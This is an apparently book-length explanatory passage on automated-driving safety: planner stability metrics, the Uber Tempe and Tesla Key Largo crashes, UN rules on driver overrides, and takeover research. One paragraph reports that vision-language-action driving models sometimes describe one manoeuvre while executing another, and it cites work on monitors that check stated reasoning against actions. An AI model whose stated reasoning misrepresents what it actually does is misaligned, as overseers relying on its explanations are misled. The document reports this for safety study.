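Even without a checker, a planner can overrule itself from one cycle to the next. Suppose passing the parked van and waiting behind it look almost equally good. A little sensor noise could make passing look better in one cycle and waiting look better in the next. If the planner always took the better-looking option, the car would swerve and brake for no reason, and the driver behind could not anticipate its movements. Keeping to the earlier choice would make the car drive smoothly, but it would react late if a child ran out from behind the van.

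Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, proposed a way to measure this instability, which they call Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC). Write *p*ₜ(*s*) for the position that the plan made in cycle *t* gives the car at a future moment *s*. The previous plan also gives it a position at that moment, so the change of plan is:

gap(s) = | pₜ(s) − pₜ₋₁(s) |

If one plan puts the car 1 m further left in three seconds' time than the previous plan did, the gap at that moment is 1 m. TPC combines the squares of these gaps over the period that both plans cover, takes the square root, and averages over a set of recorded drives. It is measured in metres, and a lower figure means steadier plans.

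The MomAD planner generates 18 candidate trajectories, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. It finds the candidate closest to its previous plan, measured by the largest distance between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. It then combines that candidate with information from the previous cycle to generate a new set of trajectories and picks the one with the highest score, so the previous plan influences the new one without determining it.

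The table gives TPC on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, for plans that extend four to six seconds ahead. Song and colleagues built MomAD on the SparseDrive planner, and the last row comes from *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026).

| Planner | TPC at 4 s | TPC at 5 s | TPC at 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 1.33 m | 1.66 m | 1.99 m |
| MomAD | 1.19 m | 1.45 m | 1.61 m |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 1.04 m | 1.31 m | 1.60 m |

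Most nuScenes roads are straight, so Song and colleagues also tested 17 scenes with turns. On those, MomAD reduced the six-second figure from 2.90 m to 1.93 m. In their results, the six-second collision rate fell by 0.26 percentage points, from 2.57 to 2.31 per cent. That is a cut of about a tenth, not the 26 per cent they claim in their summary. On the full set, with plans of up to three seconds, MomAD's average collision rate was no better than SparseDrive's (0.09 against 0.08 per cent). The tests also replay human driving, so the plans never control the car.

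Using two previous cycles instead of one did not help MomAD either. Its plans on the turning scenes became slightly less consistent, and its collision rate rose from 0.32 to 0.35 per cent. Song and colleagues suggest that the older information no longer matched the scene.

Consistency cannot be the only goal, since a planner that drove straight on whatever happened would have a perfect TPC. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found a similar case in CARLA, a driving simulator. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them in steps, from 3.64 m to nothing. At the four narrowest widths, where the right response was to stop, the planner TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs, while two other planners, BridgeDrive and SimLingo, hit the obstruction in all 12. BridgeDrive tried to get through at every width, which made it predictable but dangerous.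 SimLingo still averaged 52.2 on the simulator's usual driving score at the four narrowest widths, compared with 39.1 for TFv6, because the score rewards progress along the route.

VLA planners have similar trouble with stability. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) tested two kinds of trajectory generator on the same model. The one using flow matching produced paths that jumped between neighbouring frames, while the autoregressive one, which builds its output piece by piece, was much steadier, though this comparison rests on visual examples. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) describes another cause of instability in many of these models, which plan in fixed-length chunks, so the path can break where one chunk meets the next. According to *FastRoverVLA* (2026), some robot controllers reduce such breaks by averaging overlapping plans or by keeping the actions the robot has already committed to.

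A VLA model can also describe one manoeuvre but output a trajectory for another. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that this often happens once the model is driving in a simulator, and uses the stated decision to constrain the planner. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead proposes monitors that compare the description with the trajectory while the car drives. The stated reasoning may also give warning of larger errors. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed a model's sensor data and found that when the stated reasoning collapsed, the trajectory error was 5.3 times as large, at 21.8 m.

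### The same software, a different drive

An assessor would like the same software to do the same thing in the same situation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran two driving programs three times each through a scene with sudden braking. PDM-Lite, which follows written rules, drove at exactly the same speeds each time, while Think2Drive, which learned by trial and error, drove quite differently from run to run. Bulat and colleagues found that runs in the CARLA simulator are not reproducible even with the same seed, the number meant to fix the simulator's random choices. They therefore treated every run as a separate trial and estimated the probability that a planner would try to pass.

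The simulator causes some of this variation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so it ran every test five times. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained each design three times and tested every resulting model nine times. Real sensors are noisy too, so repeated runs also better indicate how a car would behave on the road.

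Retraining, which manufacturers do regularly, is another source of variation. *MOVER* (2026) warns against treating differences of a few millimetres between separately trained models as meaningful. Some results, such as those in *Auto-JEPA* (2026), come from one evaluation of one trained version, so they cannot show whether the next version would drive the same way.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental ADS was travelling at about 45 mph along a road in Tempe. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System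 and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
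| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm; gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

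The car lost a little speed in the last seconds only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds, but every time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Discarding the record may stop one object from inheriting another's history, but here the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so the car drove on without swerving even as the labels changed, and someone who looked only at the consistency of its plans would have seen little wrong.

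Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist. This concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber had recorded since September 2016, although the NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking.

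The delay used up most of the remaining time. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the same limits. But it had classified the situation as an emergency because those limits were already too low to avoid a collision, and a second later the hazard was closer. The car could meet the condition only if the hazard had moved or had never existed. Uber had in effect left every real emergency to the operator, and the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began.

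If a collision was unavoidable, the software slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The limits on braking kept the ride smooth, but they would have restricted the car even without the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which on the same calculation would have cut the collision speed to a little over 20 mph.

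The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

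The last protection was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then switched to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman crossing where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

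Uber afterwards removed the suppression, let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, and kept each object's history when its label changed. It also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The two versions responded very differently to the same scene, though Uber ran the simulation knowing what had gone wrong. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

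### Which braking command wins

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for switching off the factory braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to rank two competing commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars, and the factory system stayed on during automated driving. The companies also agreed that if both systems ordered emergency braking, the circumstances would determine which had priority.

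From Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is one of the ADS's functions, so some newer designs put the emergency check inside the driving system. Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop", meaning it can overrule the planner, but Waymo does not explain in its posts what the car does after the layer rejects a path. NVIDIA describes the system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end planner with a parallel "classical safety stack".

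A brake module could apply the harder of the braking commands it receives from the main software and the emergency braking system. That would have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software commanded almost no braking. But a false alarm in either system would then be enough to stop the car, and hard braking can spoil a swerve because the tyres have limited grip to share between slowing and turning. Giving the main software priority avoids both problems, but emergency braking then can't protect against the main software's mistakes.

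## When the driver takes the wheel or presses a pedal

Each of the two braking systems in Uber's Volvo based its commands on measurements from its own sensors. A driver's input, however, reaches the car only as a force on the steering wheel or a movement of a pedal, and the software has to infer from that whether the input was intentional.

### Telling a pull from a knock

In most cars, the steering column contains a thin bar that twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel against the steering's resistance. A sensor measures the twist to determine the torque (turning force), and the software times how long the torque lasts. Other sensors measure how far each pedal travels. For the brake, the software can also compare the deceleration the driver wants with what the system is already producing. Some cars detect hands on the steering wheel, and a camera may track the driver's eyes.

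None of these signals is enough alone. A knee that bumps the wheel produces a short spike in force, which a minimum duration filters out. A sleeping driver who slumps against the wheel pulls hard and keeps pulling, so the slump would look deliberate from force and duration alone. A camera can catch that case because the driver's eyes are closed, but it can't catch a driver who means to brake and hits the accelerator, because that driver presses hard, keeps pressing and looks straight ahead.

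Designers therefore have to choose a threshold that will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the car gives up the steering as soon as the force on the rim reaches *F* newtons. Light knocks are more common than hard ones, so suppose the share of knocks that reach *F* is e^(−*F*/8), where 8 N is the average peak force of a knock. A deliberate pull whose force grows by *r* newtons per second reaches the threshold after *F*/*r* seconds. The table uses invented figures for a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with the force growing by 50 N per second in a calm correction and 200 N per second in a panicked pull.

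| Threshold | Accidental overrides per 1,000 knocks | Delay to a calm correction | Delay to a panicked pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 287 | 0.20 s (6 m) | 0.05 s (1.5 m) |
| 20 N | 82 | 0.40 s (12 m) | 0.10 s (3 m) |
| 30 N | 24 | 0.60 s (18 m) | 0.15 s (4.5 m) |
| 50 N | 2 | 1.00 s (30 m) | 0.25 s (7.5 m) |

Raising the threshold from 10 N to 30 N prevents more than 90% of accidental overrides but triples the delay to real ones, and the calm driver loses the most time. If drivers also had to maintain the force for 0.2 s, every driver would travel another 6 m, but the panicked driver's delay would increase proportionally more. At the 10 N threshold, it would grow fivefold, from 0.05 s to 0.25 s.

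The car can make a better compromise if it knows where the driver is looking. Suppose nine in ten knocks happen while the driver is looking away from the road, perhaps to reach for a bag. The car could use a threshold of 10 N for a driver who is watching the road and 30 N for one who isn't. About 50 knocks in 1,000 would then cause an override, and an attentive driver making a calm correction would wait only 0.2 s. A car with a single threshold would need about 24 N to keep accidental overrides that low, and the same correction would take nearly half a second. The two-threshold system only works if the camera is right, because an alert driver whose sunglasses hide their eyes has to pull three times as hard.

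### Overriding a Level 3 system

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) describes an active lane-keeping system as "in primary control of the vehicle", so a driver who overrides it is taking over from the system.

The regulation covers steering in the most detail. A pull on the wheel overrides the system's steering when it exceeds a reasonable threshold, set to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold must include a force and a duration, and it must vary with the driver's attentiveness. A driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that the driver's eyes are mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or that the driver's head is turned mainly towards the driving task. The regulation gives no figures for force or duration, so the maker chooses them and must justify them to the technical service that assesses the car.

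The brake clause is simpler. If the driver brakes harder than the system, or uses any brake to hold the car at a standstill, the driver's braking prevails. The clause doesn't require the driver to be attentive, presumably because slowing by mistake is usually less dangerous than swerving by mistake. The accelerator may also override the system's speed control, but only while the system still meets its other requirements, such as its speed limit and following distance.

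Pressing a pedal beyond a threshold starts a transition demand, but the system deactivates only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Without that condition, a driver who braked hard with both hands off the wheel would leave the car with nobody steering.

These clauses date from the 2021 version of the regulation, in which UNECE limited the systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. A car at 130 km/h travels more than twice as far during any delay as one at 60 km/h, so the choice of threshold now matters more.

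### When the input itself would cause a crash

Regulation 157 makes an exception for all three controls by allowing the system to reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. The UN's rules define a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it.

Suppose a car is holding its lane 1 m from a lorry when the driver slumps and the wheel turns towards the lorry, so that the car would touch it in about a second. Braking at 5 m/s² for that second would leave the car only 2.5 m further back than if it had kept its speed. A car level with the middle of a 16 m lorry would still hit it, so the collision is imminent and the system may hold the car's course.

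If the driver is awake and steering away from debris that the sensors have missed, the same clause lets the system hold its course and hit it. The software compares the driver's steering with what its own sensors have detected, so suppression works better when the driver has missed something than when the sensors have. The system might still be right to resist an alert driver, because hitting debris may be better than swerving into a lorry.

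The clause permits suppression but doesn't require it, so one approved car could resist a pull of the wheel towards the lorry while another turned. A person who drives both cars would have no easy way of knowing how each would respond.

A separate UN regulation on pedal error already applies the same idea to ordinary driving. It covers systems that limit acceleration when the driver of a stationary car presses the accelerator hard with an obstacle just ahead. Japan plans to require such systems on new cars with automatic gearboxes from September 2028.

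Regulation 185 allows makers to go further than Regulation 157, under which the system evaluates each input and may suppress a dangerous one. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that systems must have safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and it gives "disabling manual controls when the ADS is active" as an example. Disabling the controls makes the vehicle easier to assess, because nobody has to test how the software evaluates each input. It would also protect a sleeping passenger in a car that can bring itself to safety. But it prevents the driver from correcting the system's mistakes, so it requires stronger evidence that the system can manage without the driver.

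Governments were still discussing the provision a year before the vote. The drafting group produced a consolidated text for Regulation 185 and GTR 26 in May 2025, and on 24 June 2025 China proposed an amendment to the text's provision on suppression of controls. GlobalAutoRegs lists China's proposal among the drafting papers and also records a separate proposal about the state of the vehicle's controls.

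Inside Global Tech described the draft in May 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the last amendments before the vote changed numbering, fallback requirements and data recording. The summary lists no changes to the controls, so the approach that Inside Global Tech described probably survived. The drafting group still considers the matter unfinished, and its list of future work includes "ADS deactivation" among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

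### Overriding driver assistance

The rules give much more weight to the driver's input at Level 2. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) makes the driver responsible for dynamic control, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The system helps "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time".

Unlike Regulation 157, the regulation sets a figure for steering. Drivers must be able to override the system's steering with no more than 50 N of effort, which is a torque of about 9.5 Nm on a wheel 38 cm across. Makers can choose a much lower threshold. In the invented example, a car that used the full 50 N would have almost no accidental overrides, but a calm correction would take a whole second.

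| Driver's input | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides above a threshold that depends on force, duration and attentiveness | Overrides with no more than 50 N of effort |
| Brake | Overrides if harder than the system's braking; a firm press also starts a transition demand | Overrides if harder than the system's braking; speed control stays off until the driver restarts it |
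| Accelerator | May override within the system's other limits; a firm press also starts a transition demand | Overrides if it asks for more than the system; speed control resumes afterwards |
| An input about to cause a crash | The system may reduce or suppress it | No exception to the driver's priority; emergency braking stays available |

A Level 2 car responds differently when the driver releases the brake than when the driver releases the accelerator. A driver who brakes may have seen something the system missed, and the car could hit it if it sped up again by itself. Drivers usually press the accelerator to get past something, and once they release it, the car only has to return to its earlier speed.

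Regulation 171 doesn't let the assistance system weaken the driver's steering on the grounds that a crash is likely, but it also forbids the system to deactivate or suppress automatic emergency braking. The UN's rules on emergency braking do allow a manufacturer to let the driver interrupt it with a clear action, such as flooring the accelerator. Under those rules, this counts as a sign that the driver knows about the danger, although a driver might also do it by pressing the wrong pedal.

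Another clause covers drivers who accelerate past the system's maximum speed for assistance, which can't be higher than the country's maximum speed limit. The manufacturer must keep the car controllable when this happens. For example, UNECE says the steering assistance shouldn't end while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car may therefore keep steering at a speed where it would normally stop helping, because suddenly dropping the steering would be worse.

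Under Regulation 171, a driver who looks at the dashboard is not looking at an area relevant to the driving task. Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, proposed guidance for Regulation 185 that counts the instrument display as relevant, along with the windscreen, side windows and mirrors. The difference may be justified, because a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, while a person about to take over from an ADS may need to check the speed first.

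### Manoeuvres the driver didn't ask for

Drivers may also need to stop a manoeuvre the system has started. Regulation 171 classifies manoeuvres by who starts them. In a driver-initiated lane change, the driver gives the command, for example with the indicator. In a driver-confirmed one, the system proposes the change and makes it only if the driver agrees. A system-initiated lane change goes ahead unless the driver stops it, so a driver who isn't paying attention will let it happen.

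The 2024 text set some general conditions for system-initiated manoeuvres but left the detailed requirements blank, marked "Reserved". The system must not start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning the driver about disengagement. It must inform the driver early enough to react, at least three seconds ahead where possible. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 108 m in that time. The car must also normally indicate for at least three seconds before it starts to cross the lane marking, which warns drivers behind.

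UN members have since updated the rules to add the missing details. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, cars may now start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. They may do this with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all types of road, including city streets. To stop an unwanted lane change, a driver can steer against it or switch the system off. Braking overrides only the system's control of speed. On a motorway, the driver may therefore have to notice the manoeuvre, decide that it's unsafe and get both hands back on the wheel before correcting it.

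ETSC argues that drivers naturally pay less attention as systems become more capable, and that people are bad at supervising passively. It had raised similar worries before a UN workshop in September 2024. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, it objected that the driver would remain responsible for a crash even though the system had chosen the manoeuvre. Drafting papers from the same month in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* include a Swedish proposal about suppressing system-initiated manoeuvres.

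UNECE's own introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that drivers tend to supervise a system less closely the better it is, and that monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere. This weakens the argument supporters can make that the car checks that the driver is watching the road before it moves. A driver who is daydreaming with eyes on the road would pass the check, and might not stop a bad lane change in three seconds.

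### Switch off, share or resume

Drivers often want to adjust the car's path a little without taking over completely. Suppose a driver using lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, wants to move half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room. When the driver turns the wheel, the car could switch lane centring off, blend the driver's steering with its own, or let the driver steer for a moment and then resume centring.

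If the system switches off when the driver steers, it is clear who is steering, provided the driver notices. A driver who doesn't notice may let go of the wheel, thinking the car is still steering. The driver also has to turn the system on again after every small correction, and may learn not to make them. At Level 3, Regulation 157 requires the system to deactivate when a driver who is holding the wheel overrides its steering, and the car must not switch automatically to a lower level of continuous assistance.

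In a blended design, known as haptic shared control, the driver and the motor turn the same wheel. The motor might steer the car back towards the middle of the lane with 20 N at the rim for every metre the car is off centre. A driver who moves half a metre left to pass a cyclist then has to hold 10 N against the motor. If the designers double the motor's strength, the car keeps to its lane better, but the driver has to hold 20 N. If the motor cuts out, the driver's force is unopposed and steers the car further left.

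Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing Control with Haptics*, tested shared steering with 42 drivers in a fixed-base simulator. Compared with manual driving, drivers who shared control through the curves reversed the direction of the wheel 16 per cent less often, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11 per cent smaller. When the automation steered alone, the largest deviation was 35 per cent smaller than with manual driving, so the human's involvement made steering in those curves less accurate. The argument for sharing control is that a driver whose hands are already on the wheel is better placed to notice and correct a fault in the automation, but an experiment on accuracy in curves can't show how large that benefit is.

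Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) looked at what happens when steering guidance stops, in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* Thirty-two people each drove a simulator five times, once without guidance and once with each of four kinds. Two kinds pushed on the wheel continuously, and the other two did nothing until the car was more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. Towards the end of each guided drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

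All four kinds of guidance prevented deviations of more than 0.7 m. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, and drivers preferred its weaker version to the simpler passive one. But continuous guidance sometimes worked against the driver's own steering. When it stopped, drivers also steered worse briefly, which did not happen with the passive kinds. A designer who wants drivers to cope with a sudden failure may therefore have to accept less accurate lane keeping.

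In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, favours shared control of the steering. When it first rated the safeguards in driver assistance systems, in March 2024, it required that lane centring stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, because it thought that switching off would discourage drivers from taking a physical part in the driving. Across all its criteria, IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. In a later survey, IIHS researchers found that owners of cars with cooperative steering were more willing to steer for themselves when a situation called for it. The survey measured what owners said they would do, and people who like to steer may also choose different cars, so it can't show that the design caused the difference.

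Regulation 171 allows the system to stay active while the driver overrides it, as long as the driver's input has priority "during the overriding period". It mentions small steering corrections, such as avoiding a pothole. Because the system stays active, the car can resume steering without a button press, but the regulation doesn't define when the overriding period ends. If the driver steers away from a cyclist and relaxes the pull on the wheel while still beside them, a car that resumes at once will move back towards the middle of the lane and reduce the cyclist's room. A car that waits several seconds may leave the lane if the driver has already let go.

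### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. McGee had set the speed to 45 mph but was pressing the accelerator to go faster. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and the car went straight through at just over 60 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose two occupants had got out and were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

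When McGee pressed the accelerator, he overrode Autopilot's braking but not its steering. The car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but the automatic steering kept the car in its lane. A driver who feels the car following the road can easily assume that it will also stop for whatever is ahead. McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake.

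Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case went to trial in a federal court in Miami in July 2025. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on roads with junctions, that the car did too little to check whether drivers were paying attention, and that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated what the system could do. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame, because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road and had overridden Autopilot with his foot. It also said no car in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash.

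On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, which consisted of its share of about $43 million plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

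Tesla's argument about the pedal was strong on the question of braking. A driver who holds down the accelerator is asking the car not to slow, and Regulation 171 now requires that input to override the speed control. The jury blamed McGee more than Tesla, which fits that view. But his press on the pedal was poor evidence that he was supervising the car. He pressed firmly and long enough to pass any test of force and duration while he was looking for a phone. A camera that tracked his eyes could have detected that he was looking away from the road, and the car could then have sounded an alarm.

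Even under the newer rules, that alarm might not have come in time. At speeds above 10 km/h, Regulation 171 requires a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds, a stronger one within another three, and an instruction to take control within five more. At 60 mph, a car travels about 135 m before the first warning is required.

If the car had switched off its steering assistance when McGee pressed the accelerator, he would not have had the false impression that it was driving itself, and he might not have reached for the phone. But the same design could cause a different crash if a driver with both hands off the wheel sped up to overtake and suddenly lost steering assistance.

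At the end of August 2025, Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

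## When the vehicle asks a human to take over

In Key Largo, the driver pressed a pedal unprompted, and the car had to interpret that input. When the ADS in a Level 3 car can't continue, it prompts the fallback user with a transition demand, and that person has to put down the phone or newspaper and drive. The car also needs a safe course of action in case the person is asleep, ill or slow to respond.

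### From the demand to the handover or the stop

Under UN Regulation 157, the timing of a takeover demand depends on whether the system can foresee the need for one. If the system knows that it must stop driving at a certain motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. If it meets unexpected roadworks or heavy rain, or detects a fault in itself, it must issue the demand at once. The same applies if the person unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

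The demand begins with a visual warning and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds the warning must intensify and include something the person can feel, such as a shaking seat or a tug on the belt. The system keeps driving throughout. If the person still hasn't taken over, the system begins an automatic stop, at least ten seconds after the demand began unless a severe failure requires an earlier stop. Under the 2021 text, the car then slows in its own lane with its hazard lights on, and is meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

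The table converts these times to distances, assuming that the car holds its speed until the stop begins and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Stage | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger warning, after 4 s | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the automatic stop, after 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Standstill | 201 m, after 14 s | 524 m, after 19 s |

At 130 km/h, a system nearing its exit therefore has to ask for help more than half a kilometre in advance.

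The system also checks that the person is available before it needs them to take over, looking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the person. If they don't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If the system took all the time allowed, a car at 130 km/h would travel about 2 km after the last sign of availability before it could begin an automatic stop. The ADS is still driving over that distance, so the delay is dangerous only if the person has to take over sooner.

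### Is the person ready?

TRL's *Technical study for General Safety Regulation, driver assistance monitoring systems DAMS* uses the phrase "available, ready, able and willing driver". A person can meet some of these conditions and not others. Someone reading a novel is available but not ready to drive, and someone having a stroke may be looking straight ahead but can't steer.

Under Regulation 157, taking the wheel in response to a takeover demand ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the person is attentive. Regulation 185 has a similar check. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, explains that the system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control.

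Part of that check concerns where the person is looking. The draft referred to a gaze towards "a" driving task relevant area until the working group changed "a" to "the" in May 2026. The change matters because the accompanying guidance treats the windows, mirrors and instrument display as separate zones of a single area. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the person may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the ADS feature and the situation. A glance through the windscreen might be enough for someone who takes over in a slow queue, but someone who has to change lanes around a broken-down lorry should also have checked a mirror, which a camera could confirm.

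A gaze check could not establish that the person noticed a motorcycle in the mirror. ETSC makes the same objection to gaze checks in driver assistance, but it is more serious for a fallback user, who may have spent the past hour watching a film and have no recent knowledge of the traffic.

Makers can test their warnings and checks on real people, but the results depend on who takes part. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance that participants should reflect the system's expected users and not all be engineers. It also encouraged makers to use calculations to explain the number of participants. But on the same day, it proposed deleting references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing the fallback response, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

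The number of participants strongly affects what a takeover test can show. Suppose a maker wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than one person in 100 would fail to take over safely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.01, that chance falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches 299. If a maker tested 26 people and all of them succeeded, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 11 per cent.

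### Touching the wheel and driving well

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a driving simulator for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph and occasionally asked them to take over, with no hazard ahead and no deadline. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. A typical response took about four and a half seconds when they had nothing else to do and about six when they were reading a magazine. At 130 km/h, a car travels 217 m in six seconds and more than 900 m in 25.7.

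Other experiments have produced much faster responses. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that the average of their mean takeover times was about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Warnings they could hear or feel worked better than purely visual ones.

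Urgency probably explains much of the gap between the two results. If a researcher places a stationary car six seconds ahead, participants either react within six seconds or crash, so the experiment can't record a calm response of ten seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's participants could finish their sentence before taking over. A designer who set the warning time from the urgent experiments would leave too little time for people responding without an emergency.

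Both figures measure how long people take to resume control, which is a poor guide to how well they then drive. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues followed drivers for longer after the handover and found that they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A car at 130 km/h travels well over a kilometre in that time, and under Regulation 157 the handover would count as complete near the start of that distance.

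*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) covers 51 experiments on Level 3 driving. Activities other than driving made takeovers worse, especially when they occupied the driver's eyes and hands. The evidence that shorter warnings impaired performance was weak. The kinds of extra information that researchers had tried giving drivers during the takeover made no measurable difference, which is discouraging for makers who hope to solve the problem with a better display.

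Most of this research took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants usually know that a takeover is coming. An owner might go for weeks without a transition demand and then get one after an hour of dozing. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 are longer than the average takeover time in nearly all of these studies, but an average is a poor guide to how long the slowest people take. If one person in 100 took longer than ten seconds, a fleet that issued 100,000 demands a day would make 1,000 automatic stops a day.

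### Failures without a warning

A system can request a takeover only for problems it detects. If the sensors miss a barrier across the lane, the software treats the lane as clear and does not issue a request. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch such errors, but at Level 3 the maker has to prevent them, since the person in the seat may be reading.

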